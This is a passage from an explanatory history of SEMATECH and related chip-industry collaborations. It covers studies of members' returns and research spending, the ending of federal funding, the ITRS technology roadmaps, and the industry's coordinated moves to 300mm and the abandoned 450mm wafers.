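| 1991 | 84 | 93 | 9 |

The Japanese lead was widest in 1987, the year the companies founded SEMATECH, and by 1989 American factories had closed eight points of the 19-point gap. But SEMATECH's own factory finished its first chips only in March 1989, and the consortium turned to helping suppliers later that year. American companies were therefore catching up before SEMATECH had much to offer them. Its meetings may have helped a little, but VLSI Research seems to have given SEMATECH too much credit.

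In its September 1992 review, GAO concluded that SEMATECH had shown that a consortium with public money could improve an industry's technology. It also thought SEMATECH had promised too much. The consortium had aimed for world leadership by the end of 1992 but would only match Japan in equipment, and Japanese factories would still make chips more cheaply because of their higher yields. GAO was unsure whether another industry could repeat this result. It had no way to compare what SEMATECH's members did with what they would have done on their own, and in July it had said that SEMATECH's role in the improvement in American market share was "not clear".

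### Rates of return and share prices

Few studies tried to estimate what members earned on their dues. *Quantifying the private returns to collaborative research* (Link and Finan, 1997) attributed this shortage to a belief among consortium managers and members that the results would lack rigour. In 1996, Link, Finan and the economist David Teece had calculated the members' rate of return on a sample of SEMATECH projects that had finished by April 1993.

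Flamm and Wang call the underlying figures "somewhat suspect", because the members had never consistently tracked what they gained. Some companies were willing to guess and others weren't, and the researchers counted the missing answers as zero. Suppose ten companies each pay $1 million towards a project. Four say they gained $3 million each, and six give no figure. The calculated gain is $12 million on $10 million, a return of 20 percent. If the other six had also gained $3 million each, the true return would be 200 percent. Link, Teece and Finan accepted that their method probably understated the members' return. They did not try to estimate the return to society, which would include gains to suppliers, companies outside SEMATECH and people who buy chips.

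SEMATECH later gave a much higher number. When the consortium was nearly 20 years old, its strategist Randy Goodall told a conference that members were getting a 540 percent annual return on their investment and had received $2 billion in value over the previous five years. Silicon Semiconductor's *SEMATECH's collaborative model* reports both figures but not how they were calculated. Two billion dollars over five years is $400 million a year, which at a 540 percent return implies that members were paying between $60 million and $75 million a year. They had paid about $100 million a year in the early 1990s, and Flamm and Wang report that they paid more than that after the federal subsidy ended. Either the members' payments had dropped a lot by the time Goodall spoke, or the 540 percent covered only part of what they spent.

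In a 1996 doctoral dissertation at the University of Texas, John Horrigan used event studies instead of asking the companies for information. An event study measures how a company's share price changes when news comes out, after allowing for the movement of the whole market. If the market rises 1 percent and a share that normally moves with it rises 3 percent, the researcher attributes the other 2 percent to the news.

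Horrigan examined how members' share prices responded to SEMATECH's technical announcements. Flamm and Wang report that shares rose strongly for members that both made chips and built systems with them, such as IBM, Hewlett-Packard and AT&T, but hardly moved for companies that mainly sold chips, such as Intel, Texas Instruments and AMD. This is roughly what one would expect if competition forces chip sellers to pass a shared saving on to their customers, as Katz and Ordover argued, because a company that uses its own chips is one of those customers. It is still a little surprising that SEMATECH's news could move the share price of a company as large as IBM, for which the dues were a tiny expense.

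There was also some evidence that companies outside SEMATECH gained from the announcements. If they did, firms that had paid nothing received part of the benefit, which is one of the better arguments for public funding.

### Did members spend more or less on research?

*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) considers two hypotheses about how SEMATECH affected its members' research spending. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, companies neglect research that would leak to their rivals, and SEMATECH makes them pay for it together. Members' spending should then rise, but by no more than their dues, which were about 1 percent of sales. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, members stop repeating experiments that the consortium has already done, so their spending should fall.

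Irwin and Klenow thought the case for a subsidy depended on whether SEMATECH's purpose was to commit its members to research spending or to help them share research. If the purpose was commitment, each company would have preferred to let the others pay, and a subsidy could persuade them to join. If it was sharing, the members saved money by cooperating and should have needed no government help.

They collected the 1970 to 1993 accounts of 71 American companies whose main business was semiconductors. Only six of these had belonged to SEMATECH: AMD, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, National Semiconductor and Texas Instruments. The sample left out members with a different main business, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, although shares in companies of this kind had responded most to SEMATECH news.

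The members' research intensity, meaning research spending divided by sales, averaged 10.5 percent before 1988 and 11.4 percent afterwards. Among the other companies it jumped from 7.4 to 11.3 percent. At first sight the members had cut back by three points compared with everyone else. But the group of non-members was changing as young companies with large research budgets joined the industry, so Irwin and Klenow estimated an equation that allows for this:

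research intensity = company effect + year effect + age effect + r × last year's research intensity + s × membership

The company effect accounts for firms that always spend a lot on research, and the year effect accounts for booms and slumps that hit everyone. The model includes an age effect because young companies often have research costs before they have many sales, and last year's figure because budgets change slowly. Membership is 1 in the years when a company belonged to SEMATECH and 0 otherwise, so s is the change in research intensity, in percentage points of sales, associated with membership.

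In Irwin and Klenow's published estimates, SEMATECH membership reduced a firm's research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percent of its sales. They took 1.4 percent as typical and applied it to 1991, when the members in their sample had sales of $20.7 billion and spent 10.6 percent of that on research. By this estimate, the members would have spent 12 percent without SEMATECH, or about $300 million more. That reduction equaled 9 percent of all the research spending in the sample. They concluded that SEMATECH had mostly helped its members avoid duplicating one another's work.

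The $300 million looks rather high because it exceeds SEMATECH's whole annual budget of about $200 million and comes from only six companies. On average, each company would have had to save $50 million a year after paying its dues. SEMATECH would then have been replacing research worth at least a quarter of its own budget at each company, while spending about a third of its money on its own facilities.

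Irwin and Klenow also looked at profits. If members get the same research for less money, their profits should rise by as much as their research spending falls, which here is one or two points of sales. Irwin and Klenow estimated a rise of five to seven points. They call this broadly consistent with sharing, but it is about four times what sharing would produce. The estimated effect of membership probably includes something else that happened to these companies after 1988. If so, the estimate for research spending may have the same problem.

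They found no statistically significant effect on investment or labour productivity growth. They also polled all 14 members about their research spending, and five replied. Three said SEMATECH had made no difference, because they took their dues out of an unchanged budget. The other two said it had let them spend less.

### Rerunning the numbers

Flamm and Wang obtained some of the data and the computer code and tried to reproduce the results, with limited success. Irwin and Klenow had swapped two parts of their main table, so that the estimates for research divided by sales appeared under research divided by assets, and the other way round. One of the estimates was also wrong by a factor of a hundred. The published figure was −1.04, and the data gave −0.01, which is practically no effect. Flamm and Wang couldn't reproduce most of the standard errors either. (A standard error shows how far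 chance alone might push an estimate. As a rule of thumb, an estimate should be about twice its standard error before one can rule out zero.)

The estimate next to it in the table survived, at −1.53. That estimate gives more weight to companies with more assets, while the other counts every company equally. There is a case for weighting by assets, because a start-up with few sales can spend several times its revenue on research, and a few such companies can dominate an unweighted estimate. But it's uncomfortable that the main finding disappears when every company counts equally.

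The comparison group was also a problem. Flamm and Wang sorted the 71 companies by what they made. Only 11 sold a broad range of chips, including all six SEMATECH members. Another 27 made a narrower range, ten designed chips but did not manufacture them, 11 made only simple devices such as single transistors, and 12 were not directly in the business of producing semiconductors. Flamm and Wang then added 46 companies and extended the accounts to 1998. The table gives their estimates of s, in points of sales, with standard errors in brackets.

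| Companies compared | Accounts up to | Every company counts equally | Large companies count more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 71 in the original sample | 1993 | −0.01 (0.56) | −1.53 (0.52) |
| Broad-range makers only | 1993 | −0.21 (0.90) | −1.29 (1.14) |
| Broad and narrow makers | 1993 | −0.68 (0.71) | −1.52 (0.55) |
| The same plus chip designers | 1993 | +0.07 (0.80) | −1.21 (0.52) |
| Broad-range makers only | 1998 | +1.24 (0.74) | −2.28 (0.92) |
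| Broad and narrow makers | 1998 | −3.96 (5.04) | −2.25 (0.69) |
| The same plus chip designers | 1998 | −6.53 (8.47) | −3.70 (1.37) |

The estimates weighted toward large companies are all negative, and all but one are at least twice their standard error. When all companies count equally, the estimates range from a rise of 1.2 points to a fall of 6.5, and none reaches twice its standard error. Most of the estimates became less precise with the extra data, although more data normally makes estimates more precise.

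Flamm and Wang also corrected for a known bias that arises when an equation with company effects uses last year's value to predict this year's and the data cover only a few years. The corrected estimates are mostly negative, but as a group they are too imprecise to show any effect.

Some of the results are hard to believe. Because budgets adjust slowly, the long-run effect of membership is s divided by (1 − r). For the broad-range makers up to 1998, in estimates that give large companies more weight, r is 0.74 and the long-run effect is a fall of almost nine percentage points in research spending as a share of sales. Members were spending about 11 percent of sales on research, which implies that they would have spent about 20 percent without SEMATECH.

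Flamm and Wang then let the effect vary by period, because SEMATECH had changed so much. Members stood out in 1998, when they were five or six points below the level predicted from their past behaviour and the rest of the industry. Research spending as a share of sales jumped across the industry that year. Flamm and Wang speculate that members' earlier joint investments let them hold back while other companies rushed to catch up, but one unusual year is weak evidence.

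For equipment and materials suppliers they found no clear effect of joining SEMI/SEMATECH, the suppliers' association.

They conclude that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat, "to the extent that these exercises can be believed". In an earlier talk, published in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003), Flamm had put the difference between members and other companies at about zero. The estimates still make a small fall seem more likely than a rise, but the $300 million figure is unreliable.

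### What a fall in spending would mean

Members report their dues as part of their own research spending, according to a SEMATECH official whom Flamm and Wang interviewed. A company that joins and changes nothing else will therefore report higher research spending. If its reported spending falls, it has cut its other research by more than its dues.

That can be good news, since members that stop duplicating one another's work save money without knowing any less. Sharing can also push spending up, as in Flamm and Wang's example of two companies that each begin a product only because they have split the cost of the preliminary work. If a member saves $10 million on duplicate tests and spends $10 million on a product that sharing has made worthwhile, its total spending will not change, although it has benefited from both the savings and the new product.

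Research spending also doesn't reflect some of SEMATECH's main benefits. Irwin and Klenow cite a 1992 press report that Intel believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better yields and more efficient production, while investing about $17 million a year in SEMATECH. Those savings might not appear in Intel's research budget at all.

Klenow said in Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing* that "Sematech is not worth the government money put into it." The academic paper is more cautious and describes its results as a small step towards estimating the return to society.

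Flamm and Wang argue that a fall in research spending doesn't show that a subsidy is unjustified. Even companies that join in order to commit themselves to leaky research will cut their spending if the leakage is low, as in the two-firm model at β = 0.2. They also use the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 argument that an inventor usually can't charge each customer what an invention is worth to that customer. Some worthwhile research therefore won't pay for the company that does it, even when none of it leaks. Sharing could also attract new companies to the industry by making it more profitable, and their research would offset part of the fall.

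A simpler objection to Klenow's view is that, if the $300 million estimate is right, six companies were saving three times what the federal government spent on SEMATECH each year. On these figures, the government's money was wasted only if the companies would have set up SEMATECH without it.

Opinions differ on whether they would have. SRC is some evidence for Klenow's view, since the companies founded it in 1982 without a federal grant. But SRC was cheap, and Operation Leapfrog, the industry's more ambitious scheme, had collapsed as soon as business improved. In 1992 DARPA told GAO that federal funding had been critical in 1987, when many experts doubted that the companies could cooperate at all. At the National Research Council's meeting, the lawyer Clark McFadden thought that SEMATECH would probably not have formed without the government, whose involvement made most companies feel they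 couldn't risk being left out. Neither DARPA nor McFadden was neutral, but the history of failed attempts makes their view fairly plausible.

### What Japanese consortia add

With one consortium and six members, there isn't much that statistics can do. Japan offers many more cases, because its government sponsored a long series of research consortia. Lee Branstetter and Mariko Sakakibara studied them in *Japanese Research Consortia* (1998) and *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2000). (Mariko Sakakibara is not the Sakakibara who described the VLSI Project.)

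The earlier study found that companies that often took part in consortia spent more on research and also got more out of it, as measured by patents. Part of the gain seemed to come from knowledge passing between the partners. The later study compared companies' patents in each consortium's field before, during and after the project. Consortia did better where the members had more to learn from one another and where the research was basic. Weaker evidence suggested that they did worse when the members competed directly in product markets.

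This is close to what Katz predicted from theory in 1986. His theory also suggests that SEMATECH was a hard case, since its members competed directly and its research was very applied. Shifting its focus to suppliers' machines may have reduced the rivalry, but it moved the work even further from basic research.

The rise in spending in Japan also contrasts with the apparent fall in the United States, but the two results are compatible. The Japanese consortia covered many industries and types of research, and a company may start extra projects after basic research with partners but not after joint tests of an etching machine. Patents are a crude measure, as they were for the VLSI Project, but they let Branstetter and Sakakibara measure some of what companies got out of research. The studies of SEMATECH's effect on research spending measured only what companies spent.

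### Why American chip makers recovered

Many people judged SEMATECH by what happened to the industry. American companies had been losing market share to Japan for years when they founded SEMATECH, and a few years later they were gaining share again. Gordon Moore told the National Research Council's meeting that SEMATECH had certainly played a part, along with many other factors.

Irwin and Klenow's figures show that the industry's profits began to recover in 1988, when SEMATECH was still building its factory and choosing its staff. Research usually takes at least a year to improve productivity, so something other than SEMATECH must have started the recovery.

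The exchange rate also helped American chipmakers. The dollar fell substantially in the years around SEMATECH's founding, which made American chips cheaper abroad and Japanese chips more expensive in the United States. VLSI Research told GAO that by 1992 processing a wafer cost about the same in the United States and Japan. It attributed this mostly to the stronger yen and rising Japanese costs for labour, land and finance, and partly to better use of equipment in American factories.

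Another was the 1986 trade agreement between the United States and Japan, in which Japan promised to stop its companies selling chips abroad below cost and to open its own market to foreign chips. Irwin and Klenow say the agreement reduced foreign competition. It can't have helped most American memory chip companies much, because they had largely left that market by then, but it may have helped those that stayed and American companies selling other chips in Japan.

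The third was a change in what customers bought. American companies were weak in memory chips and strong in microprocessors, which were becoming a larger part of the market. Suppose that memory makes up 30 percent of the market, and that American companies have 5 percent of memory sales and 60 percent of everything else. Their overall share is 43.5 percent. If memory shrinks to 20 percent of the market, their share rises to 49 percent, even though no company has become better at making chips.

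Short-term changes in market share can also mislead. AT&T warned GAO in 1992 that American companies usually did well in recessions and then lost ground when the market recovered. The warning was too gloomy, but one or two years of figures were weak evidence at the time.

SEMATECH's claim is more convincing for equipment suppliers, whom it helped directly. Motorola said in 1992 that almost 80 percent of the equipment in a new factory would be American, though it had first expected to buy mostly foreign machines. Intel planned to buy an extra $150 million of American equipment and materials instead of foreign ones. Both companies were well placed to know why they had changed their minds. But the cheaper dollar also made American machines more attractive, and GCA, a supplier on which SEMATECH had spent heavily, still closed.

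### The end of the subsidy

Congress had planned to fund SEMATECH for five years, but in 1992 nobody had decided how the funding should end. GAO suggested that the government could stop when American companies equalled the Japanese in equipment, costs and yields. It could also cut its share each year, or judge whether SEMATECH still created or protected American jobs. SEMATECH officials proposed continuing the funding until one of the largest members left because it was no longer getting enough out of the consortium. That would have been a strange rule, because the subsidy would have continued for as long as the largest members benefited from it.

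GAO doubted that anyone could measure SEMATECH's effect on jobs. By then several members were building factories in Europe and Asia, and others were developing chips jointly with foreign companies, as IBM was with Toshiba and Siemens.

DARPA wanted to stop reserving money for SEMATECH. It proposed $80 million for 1993 instead of the usual $100 million, and after that SEMATECH would compete with companies and universities for the same funding. GAO asked the members whether they would make up the missing $20 million. Ten of the 12 remaining members said or implied that they wouldn't. Texas Instruments and AT&T explained that the money would have to come out of their own research. SEMATECH warned that it could not meet its goals on less than $200 million a year.

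Congress renewed the funding, but in mid-1994 SEMATECH announced that it would give up federal money. Moore says the industry decided it was no longer appropriate to ask for it, which surprised people in Washington. Irwin and Klenow mention reports of a 1987 understanding that federal money would stop after ten years if SEMATECH succeeded. The payments ended in fiscal 1996, after the government had spent about $850 million.

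The members then continued SEMATECH without the federal money. Flamm and Wang report that the companies paid more than they had before the subsidy ended, and call this "the only absolutely certain thing about SEMATECH", since the companies had "actually run the experiment". Members could leave, and three already had, so those that stayed and paid the full price presumably thought they were getting something for it. The members' answers to GAO in 1992 were therefore a poor guide to what they would do, perhaps because they still hoped to keep the subsidy.

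Irwin and Klenow's short follow-up paper from November 1996, *SEMATECH*, suggests that if members were sharing research instead of duplicating it, they might want to replace any federal money that the government withdrew. The members' behaviour only partly fits that view. They paid more than before, but not necessarily enough to replace the whole $100 million a year, and foreign companies that started to join around the same time brought money of their own. The consortium that members paid for after 1996 also differed somewhat from the one that Congress had subsidised.

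The test also measures only what SEMATECH was worth to each member, as shown by that member's payments. Its value to everyone else could have been higher if companies outside the consortium bought better machines because of it, or lower if members gained mainly at those companies' expense, as Cypress feared when a supplier refused to show it a new machine. No one has added up these effects.

Moore argued that SEMATECH had been a very good investment for the government because Intel was paying more tax every quarter than the government had spent on the consortium in total. This argument works only if SEMATECH caused a good part of Intel's success, but Intel had made its money from microprocessors, which it had turned to before SEMATECH existed.

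The payments after 1996 also don't show that the early subsidy was unnecessary. By then the members had a working organisation, a factory and years of practice in dealing with one another, and public money had covered half the cost of creating them. Companies may be willing to pay to keep such a body running even if none of them would have paid to start it. Moore also counted the lack of new American members among SEMATECH's disappointments. The number of American chip companies had grown quickly during its lifetime, but essentially none of the new ones joined.

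## 1994 to 2016: Roadmaps, the 300mm wafer and industry-wide standards

By the time SEMATECH gave up federal money, chip makers were also agreeing on what the whole industry would need and by when, which cost much less than research. They published technology roadmaps, dated lists of the technical targets an industry must meet and the problems with no known solution. They also wrote common standards for a larger wafer. Both efforts relied on equipment suppliers to spend their own money on machines that would be ready by a date their customers had chosen.

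### Writing the roadmap

*Scaling Moore's Wall* (Khan, 2017) traces the first American roadmaps to SRC, which in 1984 set goals for 1994 that included lines 0.25 micrometres wide. In 1991 a White House conference produced a bolder plan, Micro Tech 2000, which aimed for a 0.12-micrometre manufacturing process by 2000. Many people in the industry thought this was unachievable and too expensive. The Semiconductor Industry Association took over in 1992 with the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, and Gordon Moore was the first chairman of the committee in charge. The roadmap covered the next 15 years in five generations of three years each. It mostly extended Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

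Working groups wrote the roadmap. According to NIST, whose staff chaired or co-chaired some of the groups, the 2013 edition had groups on 12 topics, each with its own chapter, and five more on matters that affected several topics. Each group had to reach a consensus on the state of its technology, where it was going and what might block it. The chairs looked for outside experts when a group needed them.

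In 1998 the trade associations of Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined the American one in producing the roadmap, which became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). Paolo Gargini, who led the American delegation, recalled that the first joint edition changed more than half of the previous year's figures. The groups then revised the roadmap fully in odd-numbered years and partly in even-numbered ones.

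Most of the roadmap's content was in tables. Kahng (2002), in *ITRS-2001 Overview*, reproduces two typical rows:

| Year of production | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2008 | 2011 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory chip half-pitch (nanometres) | 180 | 130 | 100 | 70 | 50 | 35 |
| Overlay accuracy (nanometres) | 65 | 45 | 35 | 25 | 20 | 15 |

Half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines in a dense pattern. Overlay accuracy is how closely each printed layer must line up with the one beneath it. A maker of printing machines could see from the third column that by 2005 its customers would want lines at a half-pitch of 100 nanometres and layers aligned to within 35 nanometres. Each generation shrinks the lines to about 0.7 of their former width, and 0.7 × 0.7 is about a half, so the same pattern takes up about half the area.

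The colour of each cell in the roadmap's tables showed how hard the target was to meet. In the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2009), one category meant that manufacturers already had a solution and were refining it, while red meant that nobody had a manufacturable one. Engineers called the red cells "red bricks". Kahng also defined a red brick as anything that would take billions of dollars of research. In the early 2000s, the red areas mostly began with targets due within five years of publication.

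Companies could publish all this because a target reveals very little. A red cell for overlay in 2008 shows rivals that everyone has a problem, and a company that solves it can still keep the solution secret. University researchers also cited the list in grant applications.

### Why suppliers worked to the dates

A chip factory can't run until it has all of its 40 or so types of machine. If each type has a 95 percent chance of being ready on time, independently of the others, the chance that all 40 are ready is 0.95^40, or about 13 percent. At 99 percent each, it is about 67 percent. A supplier that expects the others to be late has good reason to be late too, since its finished machine would sit in a warehouse until the rest arrived.

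The roadmap's published dates let each supplier see what the others were aiming for. Khan writes that during the 1990s the roadmap came to define the direction of suppliers' research. But the roadmap did not oblige anyone to place an order, so suppliers also had to trust that their customers would be ready to buy.

The roadmap was a mixed success as a forecast. Microprocessor makers competed to beat it, and the transistor's gate, the part that switches it on and off, shortened faster than any edition projected. But the 2003 edition expected processors to run at 53.2 gigahertz by 2018, up from 2.98. Power consumption stopped speeds from rising within a few years, and companies began putting several slower processors on one chip instead.

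An industry veteran quoted by CSIS called the ITRS "perhaps the best road-mapping effort of all time in any industry". That is hard to test, because there is no chip industry without a roadmap to compare it with. Moore's law had held for more than 20 years before the first edition, so the roadmap can't have been essential to it, though it may have mattered more once many specialised suppliers shared the work.

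### Why a bigger wafer makes cheaper chips

A wafer's area grows with the square of its diameter, so a 300mm wafer has (300/200)² = 2.25 times the area of a 200mm one. The number of chips grows a little more than that. Chips are rectangular, those that overhang the edge are useless, and a larger wafer has less edge for its area. A common approximation for the number of whole chips of area S on a wafer of diameter d is:

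chips = πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

A 200mm wafer holds an estimated 56 chips 20mm square, and a 300mm wafer holds 143, about two and a half times as many. Ham and colleagues put the increase at roughly 2.6 times.

Many steps, such as baking or etching, treat the whole wafer at once, so a 300mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200mm one but costs less than 2.25 times as much to process. Device makers wanted the capital cost of a 300mm factory to be at most 1.3 times that of a 200mm one. If a 200mm wafer costs $1,000 to process and the 1.3 ratio applies to the whole cost, a 300mm wafer costs $1,300, and the cost per chip falls from $17.86 to $9.09.

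The large wafer saves much less on printing, because the machine exposes the wafer one patch at a time. If printing is a quarter of the cost and rises 2.25 times, while the rest rises 1.3 times, the large wafer costs about $1,540 and each chip $10.75. Each chip is still 40 percent cheaper, but only for a company that can sell two and a half times as many chips per wafer.

### Why nobody wanted to lead

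Earlier changes of wafer size each had a leader, Intel for the move from 100mm to 150mm and IBM for the move to 200mm. The leader bought or made the test wafers, subsidised the new machines and promised to buy them once they worked. People at both companies told Ham and colleagues that this had cost more than early access was worth. Intel's first 150mm factory took two years longer than expected to reach full production, and IBM struggled to make its new machines reliable, an experience a former IBM engineer called a "fiasco".

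The machines for 200mm wafers had cost about $1 billion to develop, and those for the next size, 300mm, seemed likely to cost more than $10 billion. A 300mm wafer is so large and fragile that factories needed more automation to move it, with new carriers, software and layouts. If one company had paid for all this development, its rivals would have benefited too, because the suppliers would have sold the finished machines to everyone.

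### Two consortia for one wafer

SEMATECH set up the International 300mm Initiative in late 1995. Its 13 members were six American companies, three European, three South Korean, and TSMC of Taiwan. Some early plans had called for up to $100 million a year, but the members chose an 18-month project costing $26 million, or $2 million each. They later extended it at about $24 million a year.

The Initiative borrowed a good deal from SEMATECH. Members lent it most of its technical staff, and it used SEMATECH's cost-of-ownership model to set targets for each machine. It tested machines, about half of them at the suppliers' own sites, and reported how they performed. It did not pay to develop them, so it claimed no patents.

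Japan's ten largest chip makers considered joining but decided to form their own company, Selete (Semiconductor Leading Edge Technologies), in early 1996. The head of their planning institute told SEMATECH that the reasons were distance, language and different manufacturing philosophies. A few Japanese companies still believed that they needed unique production equipment to make their products stand out, whereas the Americans had come to see equipment as something competitors could share.

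| | International 300mm Initiative | Selete |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly budget | $24 million | $56 million |
| Staff | 68 | 150 |
| Main place of testing | suppliers' sites and a rented clean room | its own clean room, at a Hitachi laboratory |
| Longest test | 6 months | 9 months |
| Share of test wafers it paid for | 20 percent | all |
| Helped to improve the machines | no | yes |
| Who owned the improvements | the supplier | Selete, often jointly with the supplier |

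A reliability test could use 1,000 test wafers at about $1,000 each. For those wafers alone, a supplier would pay $800,000 of the $1 million cost in the Initiative and nothing at Selete. But Selete's central laboratory put competing suppliers' machines in the same building, and one American supplier held back its most important machine until Selete added safeguards, including temporary barriers between similar machines.

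### Ten carriers become two

The companies agreed most easily on standards. Factories move wafers between machines in carriers, and the uncoordinated change to 200mm had left them with ten different carrier systems. Machines also differed in the height, depth and side at which workers loaded them. Chip makers had to build custom connections or limit their choice of suppliers.

For 300mm, members of both consortia agreed to accept only two carrier systems, and told suppliers to make machines that worked with both. With 40 types of machine, the industry might need 400 combinations of machine and carrier if there were ten carrier systems, but only 80 with two. This was the first time that leading chip makers from around the world had agreed on such standards before a change of wafer size rather than after it.

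The two consortia also agreed on performance targets for 15 machines by December 1997 and for another 17 by June 1998. They had much more trouble sharing tests. They took two years of discussion to agree on a joint reliability test, though each was spending about $1 million per test on similar ones.

A carrier standard gives a chip maker a wider choice of machines without taking away anything its customers care about. Suppliers have more to lose, because a customer who can easily switch machines can bargain harder. The standards therefore depended partly on the buyers' combined market power, since the two groups together made most of the world's chips.

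### The slump and who paid for it

In November 1997 chip makers predicted that seven pilot lines for 300mm wafers would be running in 1998 and that the first high-volume factories would open in 2000. In 1998 no pilot line was running, and chip makers had postponed the first high-volume factories to 2002.

The move to 300mm wafers was delayed partly because some suppliers were late. A new Texas Instruments factory stood empty because the company couldn't get a complete set of machines. The industry was also shrinking its circuit lines faster than expected, which put more chips on each 200mm wafer and made the larger one less urgent. Then a downturn that began in 1997, made worse by the Asian financial crisis, left chip makers with factories they couldn't fill.

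By mid-1998 equipment suppliers had spent an estimated $4 billion on 300mm machines, at $25 million or more for each new tool. Ham and colleagues point out that the suppliers who had kept most closely to their customers' timetable were worse off than those who had ignored it. The Initiative's members had lost little because they had paid for testing and left development to the suppliers. Selete's members lost more because they were running a full clean room for a technology that nobody yet wanted to buy.

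The suppliers were angry. In a June 1998 newsletter, reprinted in Chip History's *300mm Semiconductor Wafers and the revolution that almost wasn't*, the analyst Dan Hutcheson reported that Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron, two of the largest suppliers, held $1.2 billion of 300mm equipment they couldn't sell, and that Applied was about to leave the Initiative and take others with it. Suppliers wanted the Initiative to postpone tests and pay for the wafers. Chip makers thought the suppliers were posturing, and noted that three of Applied's executives were among the ten best paid in Silicon Valley.

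Hutcheson admitted he was shouting to get the industry's attention, so the newsletter is better evidence of the mood than of the accounts. But some readers replied with specific complaints. They said common standards kept changing as they passed through four organisations, so suppliers were running costly reliability tests on designs they couldn't finalise, and chip makers then repeated the tests. Other readers said Selete was also behind schedule and had spent more per machine.

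The Initiative called summit meetings with suppliers, and SEMATECH considered paying to develop the machines that were furthest behind. *Whatever Happened to 450mm Wafers?* (McLellan, 2022) dates the switch to 300mm wafers in most new factories to about 2002, while *The State of 450mm Wafers. And Intel Gossip* (McLellan, 2014) puts their introduction in 2003. Volume production therefore began two or three years later than the chip makers had planned in 1997.

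Citing the delay, Ham and colleagues warn that a shared plan spreads the cost of a risky investment among many companies but also leads them all to make the same investment at the same time. If each supplier had chosen its own date, some would still have been early, but probably not all of them.

### SEMATECH admits foreign companies

The Initiative was also an experiment in working with foreign companies for SEMATECH, which had turned NEC away in 1988. In 1998 SEMATECH created a subsidiary, International SEMATECH, with all ten of its American members and five foreign companies: Hyundai, Philips, Siemens, STMicroelectronics and TSMC. The subsidiary took over the 300mm work and began a larger project on printing circuits. SEMATECH needed the foreign companies' dues because its federal money had run out, though it also cut its budget.

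Some people in Washington objected that foreign companies would now benefit from knowledge that American taxpayers had helped pay for. SEMATECH required the new members to get written permission before using unpublished data from the subsidised years, and didn't guarantee them licences to its patents. It had no Japanese members, and one SEMATECH executive thought Congress might have stopped the initiative if Japanese companies had joined.

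### Why the 450mm wafer failed

In 2008 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to move to 450mm wafers (*Intel, Samsung Electronics, TSMC reach agreement for 450 mm wafer manufacturing transition*). Wafer area would again increase by a factor of 2.25, and supporters expected costs to fall by 30 percent (LaPedus, 2014, *Is 450mm Dead In The Water?*). In 2011 the three companies joined IBM, GlobalFoundries and New York State in the Global 450 Consortium (G450C) in Albany.

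Fudzilla's *ASML pulls plug on new generation of computer chips* puts the consortium's commitment at about $825 million over five years, with a little more than half coming from suppliers, plus $200 million from the state. The governor had announced a total of $4.8 billion, which must have included a good deal of other spending. Suppliers were due to deliver more than 25 machines in 2013, and high-volume factories were planned for 2018. Borst (2013), in *CMP's Transition to 450mm Manufacturing*, quotes an Intel speaker who said in 2013 that the transition to 450mm would need "flawless and synchronized execution across the industry".

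In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022), Chiang, who ran research at TSMC, says that in about March 2013 he advised the company's founder, Morris Chang, to stop supporting the larger wafer. He thought big companies promoted bigger wafers mainly to squeeze out small ones, because suppliers would put their best technology only into the new size, which small companies couldn't afford. TSMC had gained from this when its rivals were smaller, but by then its rivals were Intel and Samsung.

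Chiang argued that sharing the work on the new wafer would put TSMC at a disadvantage because it had fewer engineers than Intel. TSMC had 6,000 in research, and Chiang guessed that Intel had 8,000. If the shared project took up 3,000 at each company, TSMC would have 3,000 left to compete with Intel's 5,000, and would fall from three quarters of Intel's number to three fifths.

Chang sent Chiang to ask the suppliers. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA all opposed the change, and Tokyo Electron refused a meeting. ASML, which makes printing machines, had no preference, since its machines would save no time on a larger wafer. In July 2013 ASML arranged a private meeting of the three chip makers in San Francisco. Intel's manufacturing chief, Bill Holt, urged everyone to share the cost, Samsung's representatives said nothing, and Chiang announced that TSMC's priority was advanced technology.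 According to Chiang, Holt walked out, and the next day Intel announced the same priority.

This is one participant's memory, nine years later, and it probably makes the end too sudden. Chiang also credits Intel with leading the change to 200mm, but Ham and colleagues, who interviewed people at both companies, credit IBM. SemiWiki dates Intel's withdrawal to 2014 and says the reported reasons were underused factories and an empty new building, which might have been enough for Intel to withdraw even without TSMC. *No Sign of 450mm on the Horizon* (McGrath, 2017) reports that the consortium carried on until the end of 2016, when its members decided against a second phase. It quotes Hutcheson, who thought the idea was "probably dead for another five to 10 years".

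The suppliers' opposition is easier to confirm, and arithmetic explains it. Suppose a chip maker needs 225 machines at $10 million each, or $2.25 billion. If its wafers have 2.25 times the area, it needs only 100 machines, and if each costs 1.3 times as much, it pays $1.3 billion. The suppliers lose the $950 million difference in sales, after paying to develop the new machine. They gain only if cheaper chips raise demand a lot, or if the change drives some of their competitors out of business.

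The same was true of 300mm wafers, but at that time more than 20 chip makers were planning to buy, and suppliers hadn't yet been through the slump. By 2014 only a few companies could afford a 450mm factory. Chip makers also had the easier option of refitting their 300mm factories or building more of them, as Semiconductor Engineering noted.

A shared date and common standards help companies that all want to make a change but are afraid to make it alone. In 2013 TSMC expected to lose ground to its rivals if the change succeeded, and the toolmakers expected to lose sales, so better coordination would not have helped much. The chip makers would have had to pay the toolmakers for their losses, and someone would have had to give TSMC a reason to stay.

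### The last international roadmap

The same shrinking of the industry weakened the roadmap. Khan cites figures from VLSI Research showing that the number of companies with their own leading-edge factories fell from 29 in 2001 to 8 in 2015. When only a few large buyers remain, they can deal with a supplier directly. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC each bought shares in ASML to support its work on the next generation of lithography machines.

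The trend that the roadmap projected was also breaking down. Smaller transistors no longer brought the old gains in speed and cost, and customers wanted different things from chips for phones and chips for data centres. According to Semiconductor Digest, the roadmap's organisers wrote that their existing method could no longer capture the whole industry. For the 2015 edition, they replaced the 17 working groups with seven teams on subjects such as system integration.

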